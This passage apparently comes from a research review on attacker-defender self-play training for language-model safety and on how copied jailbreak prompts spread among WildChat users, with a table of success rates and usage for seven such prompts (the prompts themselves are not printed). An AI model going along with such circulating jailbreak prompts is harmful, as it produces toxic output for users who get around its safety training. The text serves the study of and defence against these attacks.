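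*TriPlay-RL* (2026) acknowledges that it is still difficult to make a model safe without making it refuse too often. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) addresses this with several reward signals, and trains the attacker in advance so that the defender doesn't dominate the game. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that self-play made defenders more robust in tests outside training, and that training an attacker against several defenders produced more varied attacks than training it against one. In all of these methods, the defender trains only on prompts that its opponent can find.

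### Do successful attacks spread?

Human attackers can also share what they find. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the prompts people in WildChat used to get around the chatbot's safety training were exact copies of text circulating online. They counted uses of the seven most prominent prompts and treated an attempt as successful if either of two automatic classifiers flagged the reply as toxic. The last column gives the number of uses per user.

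| Success rate | Users | Uses | Uses per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.2% | 45 | 274 | 6.1 |
| 68.3% | 294 | 1,684 | 5.7 |
| 65.9% | 88 | 883 | 10.0 |
| 61.8% | 211 | 3,903 | 18.5 |
| 60.8% | 56 | 408 | 7.3 |
| 38.4% | 72 | 356 | 4.9 |
| 15.8% | 531 | 2,337 | 4.4 |

The most successful prompt had the fewest users and the least successful had the most, so publicity seems to matter more than success for how many people try a prompt. But the two least successful prompts also had the fewest uses per user, as we would expect if people tried a well-known prompt, saw it fail and gave up.

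Seven prompts are too few to establish either pattern, and a handful of very active users could account for the high repeat rates. The totals also combine more than a year of data from several model versions. The least successful prompt may have become famous because it worked on earlier models, then stopped working because developers trained against it. In that case, its early success did make it more common, but most of the recorded uses came later.

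Researchers could run a better test using the timestamps in WildChat. When a model update makes a copied prompt less successful, they could count the prompt's new users and repeat uses separately in the weeks before and after. A fall in repeat uses would suggest that people respond to the model's replies, while a later fall in new users would suggest that people had heard the prompt worked less well. Comparing these prompts with ones whose success didn't change would help separate both effects from a general loss of interest.

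Once someone posts an attack prompt, its text is fixed, so developers can replay it against a new model. But how often people use it can still depend on the model. If a failure occurs on one prompt in 100,000, and someone posts a prompt that triggers it, and copies grow to one prompt in 1,000, the average loss rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 even though the model hasn't changed.
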